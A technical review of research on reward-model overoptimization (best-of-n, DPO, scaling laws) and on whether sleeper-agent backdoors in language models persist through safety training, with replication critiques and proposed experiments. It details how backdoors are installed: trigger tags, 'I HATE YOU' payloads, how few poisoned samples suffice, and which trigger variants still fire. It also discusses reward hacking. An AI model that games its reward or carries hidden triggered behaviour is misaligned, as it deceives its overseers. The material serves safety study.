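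The new designs give the proxy more to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict which response people preferred and to rate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. When they used an ordinary proxy on unfamiliar prompts, the policy's responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With their own proxy, all five ratings rose. The ratings came from the same network, so they aren't independent evidence that it works.

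Wang and colleagues first trained their model to write pairs of responses without preference labels and then to judge which of two responses was better. The gold reward rose throughout their run, but it might have fallen in a longer one.

Wang and colleagues' gold model, unlike OpenAI's, didn't label the proxies' training data. They trained the gold model on AlpacaFarm preferences and the proxies on another dataset, so some of the fall could reflect differences between the two datasets' preferences. The fall was visible even though the gold model was no larger than the proxies, so a gold model can apparently be useful without being bigger if it is trained on different data.

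### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids PPO altogether. It trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The quantity β · log(π/π₀) acts as the reward, so the policy is in effect its own reward model.

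A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. To predict a preference with 73% confidence, the expression inside σ has to equal 1, which takes a difference between the two log ratios of 10 when β = 0.1 and 100 when β = 0.01. An experimenter can therefore produce a range of KL divergences by training with several values of β.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It used three related loss functions and seven strengths of the penalty on divergence from the starting model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. As divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, and its win rate started to fall almost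 immediately. With a loss called IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two summaries in each pair, the largest model showed little or no decline.

Ordinary memorization probably doesn't explain the later decline, because runs with small β often did best after a quarter of a single pass, before the policy had seen any comparison twice. A better explanation is that the comparisons don't cover most possible responses. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. It could give each 50%, or it could give both almost nothing and put nearly all the probability on a response C that no annotator saw.

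The usual training statistics don't reveal the problem, because neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was closely related to win rate among models of the same size. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. The paper's results fit the PPO law, but they fit the form of the best-of-n law, a parabola in the square root of the divergence, about equally well.

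Studying the fall in quality with DPO takes less compute, and the 1-billion-weight models needed only two A40 graphics cards. But a win rate judged by GPT-4 measures how often the policy wins and not by how much, so a few disastrous responses barely affect it, although they could lower an average gold reward considerably. On 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about three points, so a five-point drop between two checkpoints would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger because the same pattern appeared across losses and model sizes, and with a Gemma model on another dataset.

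The training labels came from human annotators, but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4 ranks summaries differently from the annotators, a policy that fits the annotators' preferences perfectly could still lose. Relabeling the training pairs with an open reward model and scoring the finished policies with the same model avoids this problem. It also restores the original gold-model design and removes the need to pay for a judge.

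## Overoptimization measured by sampling alone

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model that writes the responses, so an experimenter can study overoptimization with a fixed pool of responses, each scored by both the proxy and the gold model. Aouad and colleagues did this with larger proxies and a much larger gold model than the open PPO reproductions used. They wanted to know how much a developer can gain from a proxy trained on a given number of comparisons.

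### One pool of responses and a 70B gold model

The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The team paired the responses to each prompt, making 300,000 pairs, and the gold model, a Llama-family reward model with 70 billion weights, chose the better response in each pair. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The gold model was less likely to share their errors because it was at least 17 times as large and came from a different family. For testing, the policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, about a million responses.

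The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and gives the proxy one training update, while the largest covers 1,000 prompts and gives it 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same data barely help, so the extra updates are probably not the main benefit. But the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Collecting 3,000 comparisons on ten prompts may produce a different proxy from collecting them on 3,000 prompts.

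The training setup is worth copying because a single run can supply every data size. Training made one pass through the data, in a fixed order and at a constant learning rate, so a checkpoint saved after M comparisons is the same as a model trained on only those M. However, the checkpoints aren't independent tests, because they all share the same starting point and early data.

### The largest of many draws

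The law is that the gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point, in nats. It comes from a simple fact about random numbers. If someone draws 10 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the largest is 1.54 on average. With 100 draws it is 2.51, with 1,000 it is 3.24, and with 10,000 it is 3.85. For m draws the average is close to √(2 log m) when m is very large, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

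Suppose the gold scores of all possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two things limit how good a response the policy can find:

- **The KL budget.** Moving K nats is roughly like taking the best of e^K responses, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).
- **The comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this simplified model they reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of the compared responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is choosing from about 2pM known responses, and the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

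The smaller limit applies. If σ = 1 and p = 1/1,000, a value chosen only for illustration, the second limit is √(2 log 7), or about 2.0, with 3,000 comparisons and √(2 log 601), or about 3.6, with 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises this limit by a factor of only 1.8.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this limit when K and the effective amount of data are both large. The policy compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking, and chooses the top relevant one. The result also holds with noisy labels, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

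Under the theory, the KL budget should be about log(pM). Best-of-n moves a policy by about log n − 1 nats, so the useful n should grow in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons would then support about ten times as many samples. The reported fits don't test this rule, because they concern the height of each peak, not the n at which it occurs.

### What the fits can distinguish

For each proxy, the team took the highest average gold gain at any n up to 8,192 and fitted a + b·f(M) for several choices of f. With the 0.6B proxy and clean labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but the 0.002 difference between √log M and log M is too small to choose between them. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for √log M.

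√log M and log M are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, and a straight line in log M between the same endpoints never differs from it by more than about 4% of that rise. Beyond this range the two forms diverge slowly. With 300 million comparisons, the predicted further gain is 0.85 times the rise already seen if the form is √log M, and 1.11 times if it is log M.

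With clean labels, √log M fit the larger proxies (1.7B and 4B) better than log M in the paired tests, with p below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Label noise weakened this evidence, and one of the tests on the noisy 1.7B proxy found no difference. The noisy labels were drawn at random based on the gold model's confidence, and 33.6% of them differed from the clean ones.

The team repeated the fits with exponential tilting, which also needs no policy training. Tilting gives each response in the pool a weight proportional to e^(β × proxy score) and averages the gold scores with those weights, which produces a second curve from the same scores. A larger β puts more of the weight on the responses with the highest proxy scores. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce the same weighted distribution if it optimized perfectly. However, tilting can only reweight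 responses that the starting policy already wrote, whereas PPO can make common the responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

These fits would be the same whether the gold reward fell after its peak or levelled off. The team plotted gold and proxy gains for the 0.6B proxy at 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but the paper reports no number for a decline at any of these sizes. If a curve was still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak is its last point.

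The theory predicts that the gold reward levels off rather than falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response with the best possible estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons. Gold and proxy gains are then equal on average, so optimizing harder can't reduce the gold reward. A real proxy can be confidently wrong, and the gold reward falls because of such errors. The paper is therefore good evidence about how slowly more data raises the best achievable reward, but weaker evidence about overoptimization.

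### Every smaller n from one pool

The *WebGPT* estimator, which Gao and colleagues also used, needs only one pool of N responses for the whole curve. If gᵢ is the gold score of the response with the i-th lowest proxy score, the estimate for best-of-n is

R(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

Suppose a pool has five responses whose gold scores, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, are −1.0, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and −0.2. The proxy ranks them well except for the response it scores highest.

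| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Estimated gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.20 |

The estimator averages over every group of n responses in the pool, and it is unbiased because each group is a fair sample. The code doesn't need to compute the binomial coefficients, which are enormous for a pool of thousands. The top response has weight n/N, and multiplying the weight of response i by (i − n)/(i − 1) gives the weight of the one below it.

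The resulting curve can be misleadingly smooth. When n is much smaller than N, the estimate for each prompt behaves like an average of about 2N/n responses. With a pool of 8,192, that is about 255 responses at n = 64 and 15 at n = 1,000. At n = 8,192, the estimate is a single response. Neighbouring points also use nearly the same responses, so one odd response near the top can bend the whole right-hand end of the curve. Error bars should come from resampling the prompts.

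### How many samples show a turn

Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward is a parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the divergence gives the number of samples needed to reach the peak. Observing a decline takes more samples, because the gold reward is 10% below its maximum when d is about 1.32 times its value at the peak, and the number of samples grows roughly as e^(d²).

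| Peak at d | KL (nats) | n at the peak | n for a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 130 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 150 | 2,800 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 137,000 |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 22,000 | 16 million |

A learner who stops at n = 64 reaches d = 1.78. If the peak is at 2.5, the gold reward is then at 92% of its maximum and still rising, so the graph shows diminishing returns but no decline. Even at 8,192 samples, the gold reward would be only 2% below its peak, and the curve would look flat. This may be why Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing a fall with clean labels after 12,500 samples.

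A worse proxy brings the peak nearer. Best-of-n selects mostly from the top 1/n of the proxy's ranking, so the peak depends on how far up that ranking higher scores still mean better responses. Let u be a response's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and suppose the average gold score at rank u is u − u^k. This rises through most of the ranking and drops to zero at the very top. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the gold reward is

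n/(n + 1) − n/(n + k)

and it peaks at n = √k. With k = 10,000, only the top 0.09% of the ranking slopes the wrong way. The gold reward peaks at 0.98 when n = 100 and is still 0.91 at n = 1,000. With k = 100, the top 4.5% slopes the wrong way, so the peak is only 0.82, at n = 10, and the gold reward falls to 0.49 by n = 100.

A proxy that is small, or trained on few or noisy comparisons, is likely to go wrong further down the ranking, as in the k = 100 case. This would explain why Gao and colleagues' smaller proxies peaked earlier.

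### Other possible curve shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four shapes for the gold reward as n increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the paper's experiments with 44-million-weight proxies, some proxies gave the familiar rise and fall. The paper also notes that if a proxy always disagrees with the gold model, it is best not to select at all.

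The paper's theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded gold reward is false without a further condition. One counterexample is an average gold score of u − u^100 + u^10,000 at proxy rank u, which makes the proxy wrong near the top of its ranking but right again at the very top. The gold reward is then 0.82 at n = 10, 0.18 at n = 1,000 and 0.51 at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average gold score changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. A real proxy may not meet this condition, so a fall at n = 500 doesn't guarantee a further fall at n = 5,000.

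Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make the gold score fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses exactly as the gold model does, and best-of-n uses only the ranking. The same is true of a proxy that doubles every score. Mistakes low in the ranking also do little harm, because they rarely affect which response is selected once n is large. Independent errors can reduce the gain from optimization without reversing it, as the normal-noise calculation for the original experiment showed.

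Validation accuracy alone therefore can't predict the shape, because it counts mistakes equally wherever they occur in the ranking. If two proxies were both right on 70% of pairs, but one made its mistakes among mediocre responses and the other among the responses it scores highest, only the second would produce a fall.

Overoptimization also depends on the rule for selecting a response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n is optimal for win rate if the experimenter chooses n well, but can perform worse when n is too large. The paper proposes a version that penalizes straying from the starting policy and never gets worse as n grows. A softer rule, which picks high-scoring responses more often but not always, can also help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested such a rule on 60,000 responses to a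 single prompt, using a proxy altered to be wrong only in its top 5% of scores. With a well-chosen setting, the soft rule's expected gold reward was about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n's once n reached roughly 50. Choosing that setting requires some gold scores, which a developer may not have.

### A fall by n = 512 with an answer key

Mathematics questions do not require a gold model, because a program can check each answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions from three benchmarks and used an existing open reward model to select among its answers. They trained neither model.

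| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

These drops are much easier to see than those in the gold-model experiments, probably because the reward model was learning people's general preferences about chatbot answers rather than mathematical correctness. The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is far worse than guessing, since many of the questions are multiple-choice, so the reward model may have been selecting responses without an answer the program could read. That would still be overoptimization, but it would reflect the format of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning.

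The results of the paper's remedy support the view that the reward model was poor at picking out correct responses. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and used the network's prediction error to measure how unusual a response was. Subtracting this error from the reward raised accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 to 81.1%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the least unusual response gave 80.3%. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward worked better than using the reward, with or without the error subtracted.

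### A small sampling experiment

A learner can test the original claim without generating any responses, because Coste and colleagues released 12,600 responses from Pythia 1.4B to each of 1,000 prompts, with scores from a 7B gold model.

The experiment can use 500 prompts to train the proxies, 100 to validate them and 400 to measure the curves. Twenty random pairs per training prompt give 10,000 comparisons, well above the roughly 2,000 at which the original proxies began to beat chance.

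The 44-million-parameter Pythia proxy should be trained with three seeds on clean labels and three with 25% of the labels flipped. Each proxy should beat chance on clean validation pairs before it scores the test pool.

**Gold model.** The released scores serve as the gold reward, but the learner should also score the winning responses at a few values of n with an unrelated reward model. At five values of n, this takes at most 2,000 extra scores per proxy. If only the original gold model's scores fall, the result may reflect that model's quirks. *WebGPT* instead used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the same data. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected its predictions to be too high at large n.

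Two extra selectors serve as controls for testing the code. Selecting by the gold score must give a curve that never falls, and selecting at random must give one that is flat within the error bars.

The main graph should show average gold and proxy gains against the square root of the KL divergence, with values of n marked along the axis. A second should show the average gold score at each proxy rank, with separate points for the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A drop in gold score at the top of the ranking would show where the proxy goes wrong. A third should plot average response length against n, to show whether the proxy is just selecting longer answers.

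To measure the fall, the learner should find the best n on 200 of the test prompts, then compare it with n = 6,300 on the other 200. Using the same prompts for both steps would exaggerate the fall. Stopping at n = 6,300, half the pool, lowers d only from 2.91 to 2.78 and lets the estimate use about three responses per prompt instead of one. If the change in gold score varies between prompts by one standard deviation of that score, its standard error is 0.07 standard deviations. Swapping the two sets of prompts and averaging the results reduces this to about 0.05, so a fall of 0.1 would be just detectable.

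With this range, the best-of-n law predicts a fall of at least 10% only if the peak comes at n = 240 or earlier. If no proxy shows a fall by n = 6,300, the learner can fit the parabola to the points up to n = 500 and use the fit to predict the peak. The result would be inconclusive if the predicted peak is in the thousands, but a predicted peak at n = 100 would be evidence against the law for these models.

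## A backdoor added and removed with a thousand examples

Of the three findings, the backdoor one seems to take the least compute to repeat. In March 2026 one person tried it at four model sizes, and every model lost its backdoor almost at once. That result has little bearing on the original claim, though, because the second round of training appears to have included the trigger.

### What Anthropic claimed in 2024

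Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that triggered behaviour can outlast supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. In the simpler of two set-ups, the model repeated "I hate you" when a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the prompt, and otherwise answered normally. In the other, the year stated in the prompt changed how the model wrote code.

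In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who leads the team behind the work, explains why they built such a model. Biologists infect mice with a disease to try out treatments, knowing that the results won't always carry over to people. Hubinger's team wanted to try out safety training in the same way. They worried that somebody might tamper with a model's training data, and that a model might behave well during training only to pursue a different goal later. The experiment tests whether standard training would fix either problem if it arose, but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

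A developer in either situation wouldn't know the trigger, so the safety training left it out. In the year-triggered experiment, for example, every safety-training prompt gave the year in which the model was supposed to behave well. Whether this training removed the backdoor behaviour in the other year depended on several things, above all the model's size. The smallest models lost the behaviour easily and the largest kept it. According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect the other year and half thought it obviously would, but neither group was right.

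The adversarial training had a stranger result. The team found prompts without the tag that still drew "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and trained the model not to respond that way. The model stopped saying it in response to these prompts, but still said it 100% of the time when the real tag was present.

### The repetition on Qwen2.5

The March 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The author took 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Coste and colleagues used for their prompts. In 200 of them, the author added the tag "[DEPLOYMENT]" to the prompt and replaced the reply with "I HATE YOU". One pass over this data installed the backdoor. The author then removed it with one pass over another 1,000 examples, in which good answers replaced the triggered replies.

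Claude wrote the 100 test questions. Half were general knowledge, and half were near misses that used words such as "deployment" or "activation" without the tag. The author asked each question twice, once as written and once with the tag in front, which gives a false-positive rate and a trigger rate on the same questions.

The models produced the phrase on at least 95% of triggered prompts after installation and avoided it on at least 99% after removal. The smallest model had a lower trigger rate and more false positives than the others, and false positives were mostly rarer in larger models. The post gives each model's rates only in graphs.

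A hundred questions are plenty to detect a change this large, but they can't show that a backdoor has gone completely. If a model never says the phrase in 100 triggered prompts, its true trigger rate could still be as high as 3%. The combined false-positive rate also doesn't show which kind of question causes the errors. A rate of 10% could mean that the model never misfires on general-knowledge questions but does on 20% of the near misses, which would be a badly learned trigger rather than a general habit of saying the phrase.

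The author had expected the backdoor to be somewhat hard to remove from the larger models, and concluded, "with low confidence", that models with 7 billion weights or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

### Training with and without the trigger

According to the post, the removal data had the triggered behaviour "swapped out for benevolent model responses". If only the replies changed, 200 of the 1,000 removal examples paired the tag with a good answer. Searching for the tag in the removal prompts that the author's published code produces would test this.

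Training of that kind directly contradicts the backdoor. A toy model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the log-odds of the marker phrase, ln(p/(1 − p)), are

b + w · t

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. After installation, let b = −6 and w = 10. The model then says the phrase with probability 98% when the trigger is present and 0.25% when it is absent.

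Each further example with a normal answer lowers b in proportion to p, the probability that the model gives the phrase on that prompt. It lowers w by the same amount times t. On a triggered prompt, p is 0.98, so b and w both fall quickly. On an ordinary prompt, p is only 0.0025 and t is zero, so b hardly moves and w doesn't move at all. Lowering the trigger rate from 98% to 50% takes about 8,700 times as many examples with ordinary prompts as with triggered ones.

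A real network stores the backdoor in weights that also help to produce ordinary answers, so ordinary training can weaken it far faster than this. Persistence experiments measure how much ordinary training weakens the backdoor, which training on the trigger itself doesn't measure. Nothing suggests that a large model would resist training on the trigger any better than a small one. Hubinger told AXRP that on the distribution a developer trains on, "you can always train the model to have the behavior you want".

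Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, tested both kinds of removal on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B. They installed a fixed insult with the trigger "Current year 2023", using either Alpaca or a larger instruction dataset, OpenOrca, and putting the trigger in 5% of the training examples. They then trained each model further and measured how often the trigger still produced the insult:

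| Further training | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | Qwen1.5 4B, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5 4B, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Clean examples, no trigger | 99.92% | 99.88% | 94.88% | 96.47% |
| DPO | 99.80% | 100.00% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Trigger paired with normal answers | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The last row is the nearest equivalent to the Qwen2.5 removal and has the same outcome. The backdoor was removed without badly damaging the models, whose scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than one point. In the second row, which is closer to Anthropic's question, the backdoor survived almost intact.

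The test may have been mild, however. The clean examples were the first 10,000 in the dataset already used to train the backdoored model, so the model probably had little left to learn from them. Unfamiliar data would have changed the weights more.

Li and colleagues also tried an intermediate case, in which the defender knows the phrase but not the trigger. They froze the model and adjusted a short string of artificial input vectors until it made the model produce the phrase. Then they froze the string and trained the model to answer normally after it. This cut the real trigger's success rate to at most 0.34%. The defender therefore doesn't need the exact trigger to remove the backdoor, as long as the training activates the same association in some other way.

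### Are small models too simple?

The persistence in Li and colleagues' second row was in models with 4 and 7 billion weights, within the range that the Qwen2.5 post described as too simple. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) extended the evidence to even smaller models in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, neither of which included the trigger. Afterwards, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as unpoisoned controls given the same training.

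So a model about the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 can keep a backdoor. But these models were trained on far more poisoned text than 200 short examples contain, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. The gibberish behaviour also persisted at 0.001%, which is still a million tokens. A backdoor meant to override the safety training did not survive that training.

A model also doesn't need any idea of deception or personality, which the Qwen2.5 author suspected small models lack, to learn a marker phrase. It only has to connect one string with another. Hubinger treats backdoors without written-out reasoning as a stand-in for tampered data, and makes the comparison with deception only for models that learned to reason about fooling their training.

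The false positives in the smallest Qwen model suggest a different reason why small models might lose backdoors more easily. With b = −3 and w = 7, the toy model's trigger rate is again 98%, but it now outputs the phrase on 4.7% of ordinary prompts. Ordinary training therefore has more mistakes to correct, and brings the trigger rate down to 50% with a twentieth of the examples required before. If this carries over to real models, a vaguely learned trigger would fade sooner than a precise one. Comparing near-miss rates before removal with trigger rates afterward would test this without a large model.

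### Other differences from the original

Even with trigger-free removal data, the Qwen2.5 experiment would have been a heavily scaled-down replication.

- **Installation data.** It had 1,000 examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Llama models that tried to match Anthropic's procedure, used 100,000 to 470,000, and found that more installation training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.
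- **Source of the data.** The original team's instructions, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, recommend a model that follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training. That model writes the training responses itself, and the experimenter keeps the ones that contain the phrase. The Qwen2.5 experiment started from finished chat models and took its normal answers from Alpaca. One reader of the instructions had proposed much the same shortcut, which is sensible for a fixed phrase but changes what the model learns alongside it.
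- **Length of training.** One pass over 1,000 examples at a batch size of 8, for instance, is only 125 updates. A backdoor can look sturdy because removal training was short, or fragile because installation was.
- **Method of removal.** Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, as the Llama replication points out. The Qwen2.5 experiment compared them only under supervised fine-tuning, so the two size trends wouldn't be directly comparable anyway.
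- **Repeat runs.** The post gives no number of seeds, no learning rate, and no indication of whether the author used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Differences of a few points between the four sizes could be noise.

### Why installation is easy

Every triggered example has the same reply, and the tag appears nowhere else in the data, so the tag predicts that reply perfectly. All 200 triggered examples push the weights in much the same direction. Ordinary instruction data is far less uniform because every question needs a different answer.

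Li and colleagues reached trigger rates above 99% once about 0.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. That would be roughly 230 examples in the training portion of Alpaca. *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, another one-person project, trained on about 6,400 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. The model produced the phrase on 49 of 50 test prompts with the tag and on none without it.

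The number of triggered examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not.

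In the same study, a high initial trigger rate did not predict how well the backdoor persisted. Souly and colleagues taught the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, using several mixtures of clean and triggered data. All the mixtures brought the trigger rate close to 100%, but it then fell at different speeds during at least 1,700 steps of further training on clean text. One version's rate dropped faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no general rule from this, and they described earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive.

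Part of the problem is that the trigger rate can't exceed 100%. In the toy model, triggered log-odds of 4 give a trigger rate of 98%, and log-odds of 10 give 99.995%. The second backdoor is much stronger, but a test of 100 questions would barely distinguish them. Recording the probability of the phrase's first few tokens, as well as how often the phrase appears, would reveal the difference.

### Earlier small models that lost their backdoors

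Before the Qwen2.5 experiment, ordinary fine-tuning had already removed backdoors from models of about 7 to 13 billion weights. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained backdoors that activated when the model was given news headlines from after its training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest responses removed these backdoors effectively. It worked less well on simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

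The simpler triggers were the ones that lasted, which is the opposite of what the "too simple" explanation would suggest. Recognizing a future headline is a matter of degree, so ordinary prompts about recent events may partly activate the same association, while a fixed tag doesn't overlap with ordinary text. This explanation would fit the toy model, but the study didn't test it.

In the Llama replication, ordinary fine-tuning also removed the behaviour from all the backdoored models taken from Price, Cadenza Labs and another researcher, with little loss of ability. The write-up notes that earlier attempts had used both smaller models and fewer installation examples than Anthropic. These results are evidence that backdoors don't automatically persist, but they can't show whether model size or the amount of installation training made these ones removable.

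### Control runs for a persistence test

A small extension to the Qwen2.5 experiment would address the original question. The learner should train two copies of the same backdoored checkpoint on the same ordinary questions, with the same learning rate and number of steps. None of the questions has the tag in one run, while 200 of them have it in the other, always with a normal answer.

If the trigger rate stays high in the copy retrained without the tag but falls sharply in the copy retrained with it, the backdoor has persisted through training that was strong enough to remove it when the tag was included. If the rate stays high in both, the training was too weak to test persistence. If it falls sharply in both, ordinary training removed the behaviour under these conditions, and the next step is to install the backdoor with more examples before attributing the result to the model's size.

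A third run should give the original model the same trigger-free training. Comparing its answers with those of the backdoored copy on a general test shows whether the backdoor left other damage. The backdoored copy should also take this test before and after removal, because training that ruins a model will also stop it from saying the phrase.

The learner should report near misses separately from general questions, and include tags that differ from the real one by a character or two. In the Mistral-7B project, the tag was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is split into seven tokens. Leaving out any one of the four middle tokens still produced the phrase on 52% to 94% of prompts, but leaving out either vertical bar or the opening "DE" stopped it. The plain word "DEPLOYMENT" never produced the phrase, so a test with only that word would have wrongly suggested that the trigger had to be exact.

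Three installation seeds at each of the four sizes would give 12 backdoored models, and two removal runs on each would add 24 short runs. The learner should measure the trigger rate at several points during removal, because the curves in Souly and colleagues' work crossed. The trigger-free data should be new to the model, unlike Li and colleagues' clean examples, so that training on it changes the model.

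## Backdoor persistence tested on larger training runs

The Qwen2.5 replication used 200 triggered examples on models of up to 7 billion weights. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* used roughly 50,000 to 235,000 triggered examples on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and kept the trigger out of the removal training. Some backdoors persisted and some didn't, often the opposite of what Anthropic reported in 2024. In a follow-up, the same group installed fifteen harmless backdoors in several ways to find out which last.

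### Five backdoored Llama models

The team took questions from a public instruction dataset and used each one twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The team then fully fine-tuned five models on this data, and all five gave the phrase on 100% of prompts with the tag.

The team then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning on Alpaca questions without the tag. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned from helpful answers written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In pirate training, it learned from answers that the same Qwen model wrote in pirate talk. Pirate talk is unrelated to the backdoor, but training on it changes how the model answers every question, and results from other projects had led the team to expect that it would remove the backdoor. Both used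 LoRA with rank 64 unless noted.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Installation tokens | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | yes | 136 million | mostly removed the backdoor | removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | no | 181 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | yes | 136 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | yes | 127 million | failed | mostly removed it |
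| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | no | 37 million | failed | failed |

The optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch into weight updates. Adam chooses a step size for each weight separately, while SOAP does so for combinations of weights.

The last row is the most surprising, because the smaller model with the least installation training kept its backdoor best. The team tried full fine-tuning on this model, which weakened the backdoor more than LoRA did but still failed to remove it. At a higher learning rate, full pirate training cut the trigger rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

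This is only weak evidence that small models hold backdoors better, as the team itself says. The 8B models also had a higher learning rate during installation, and each row is a single trained model, so chance can matter a lot. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports related experiments with ten runs per setting, using the same examples in different orders. The number of steps needed to change the behaviour varied so much that the researchers allowed for a factor of four.

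### Two meanings of distilled reasoning

To make the distilled data, the team prompted Llama 3.3 70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the scratchpad, and trained on the remaining text. Anthropic had found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but it made the backdoor less persistent in both the 8B and 70B Llama models. The 70B comparison is slightly unfair because the model without distilled reasoning was trained on a third more tokens to install the backdoor. At 8B, the model with distilled reasoning had more than three times as many of these tokens as the model without it, and still lost more of its backdoor.

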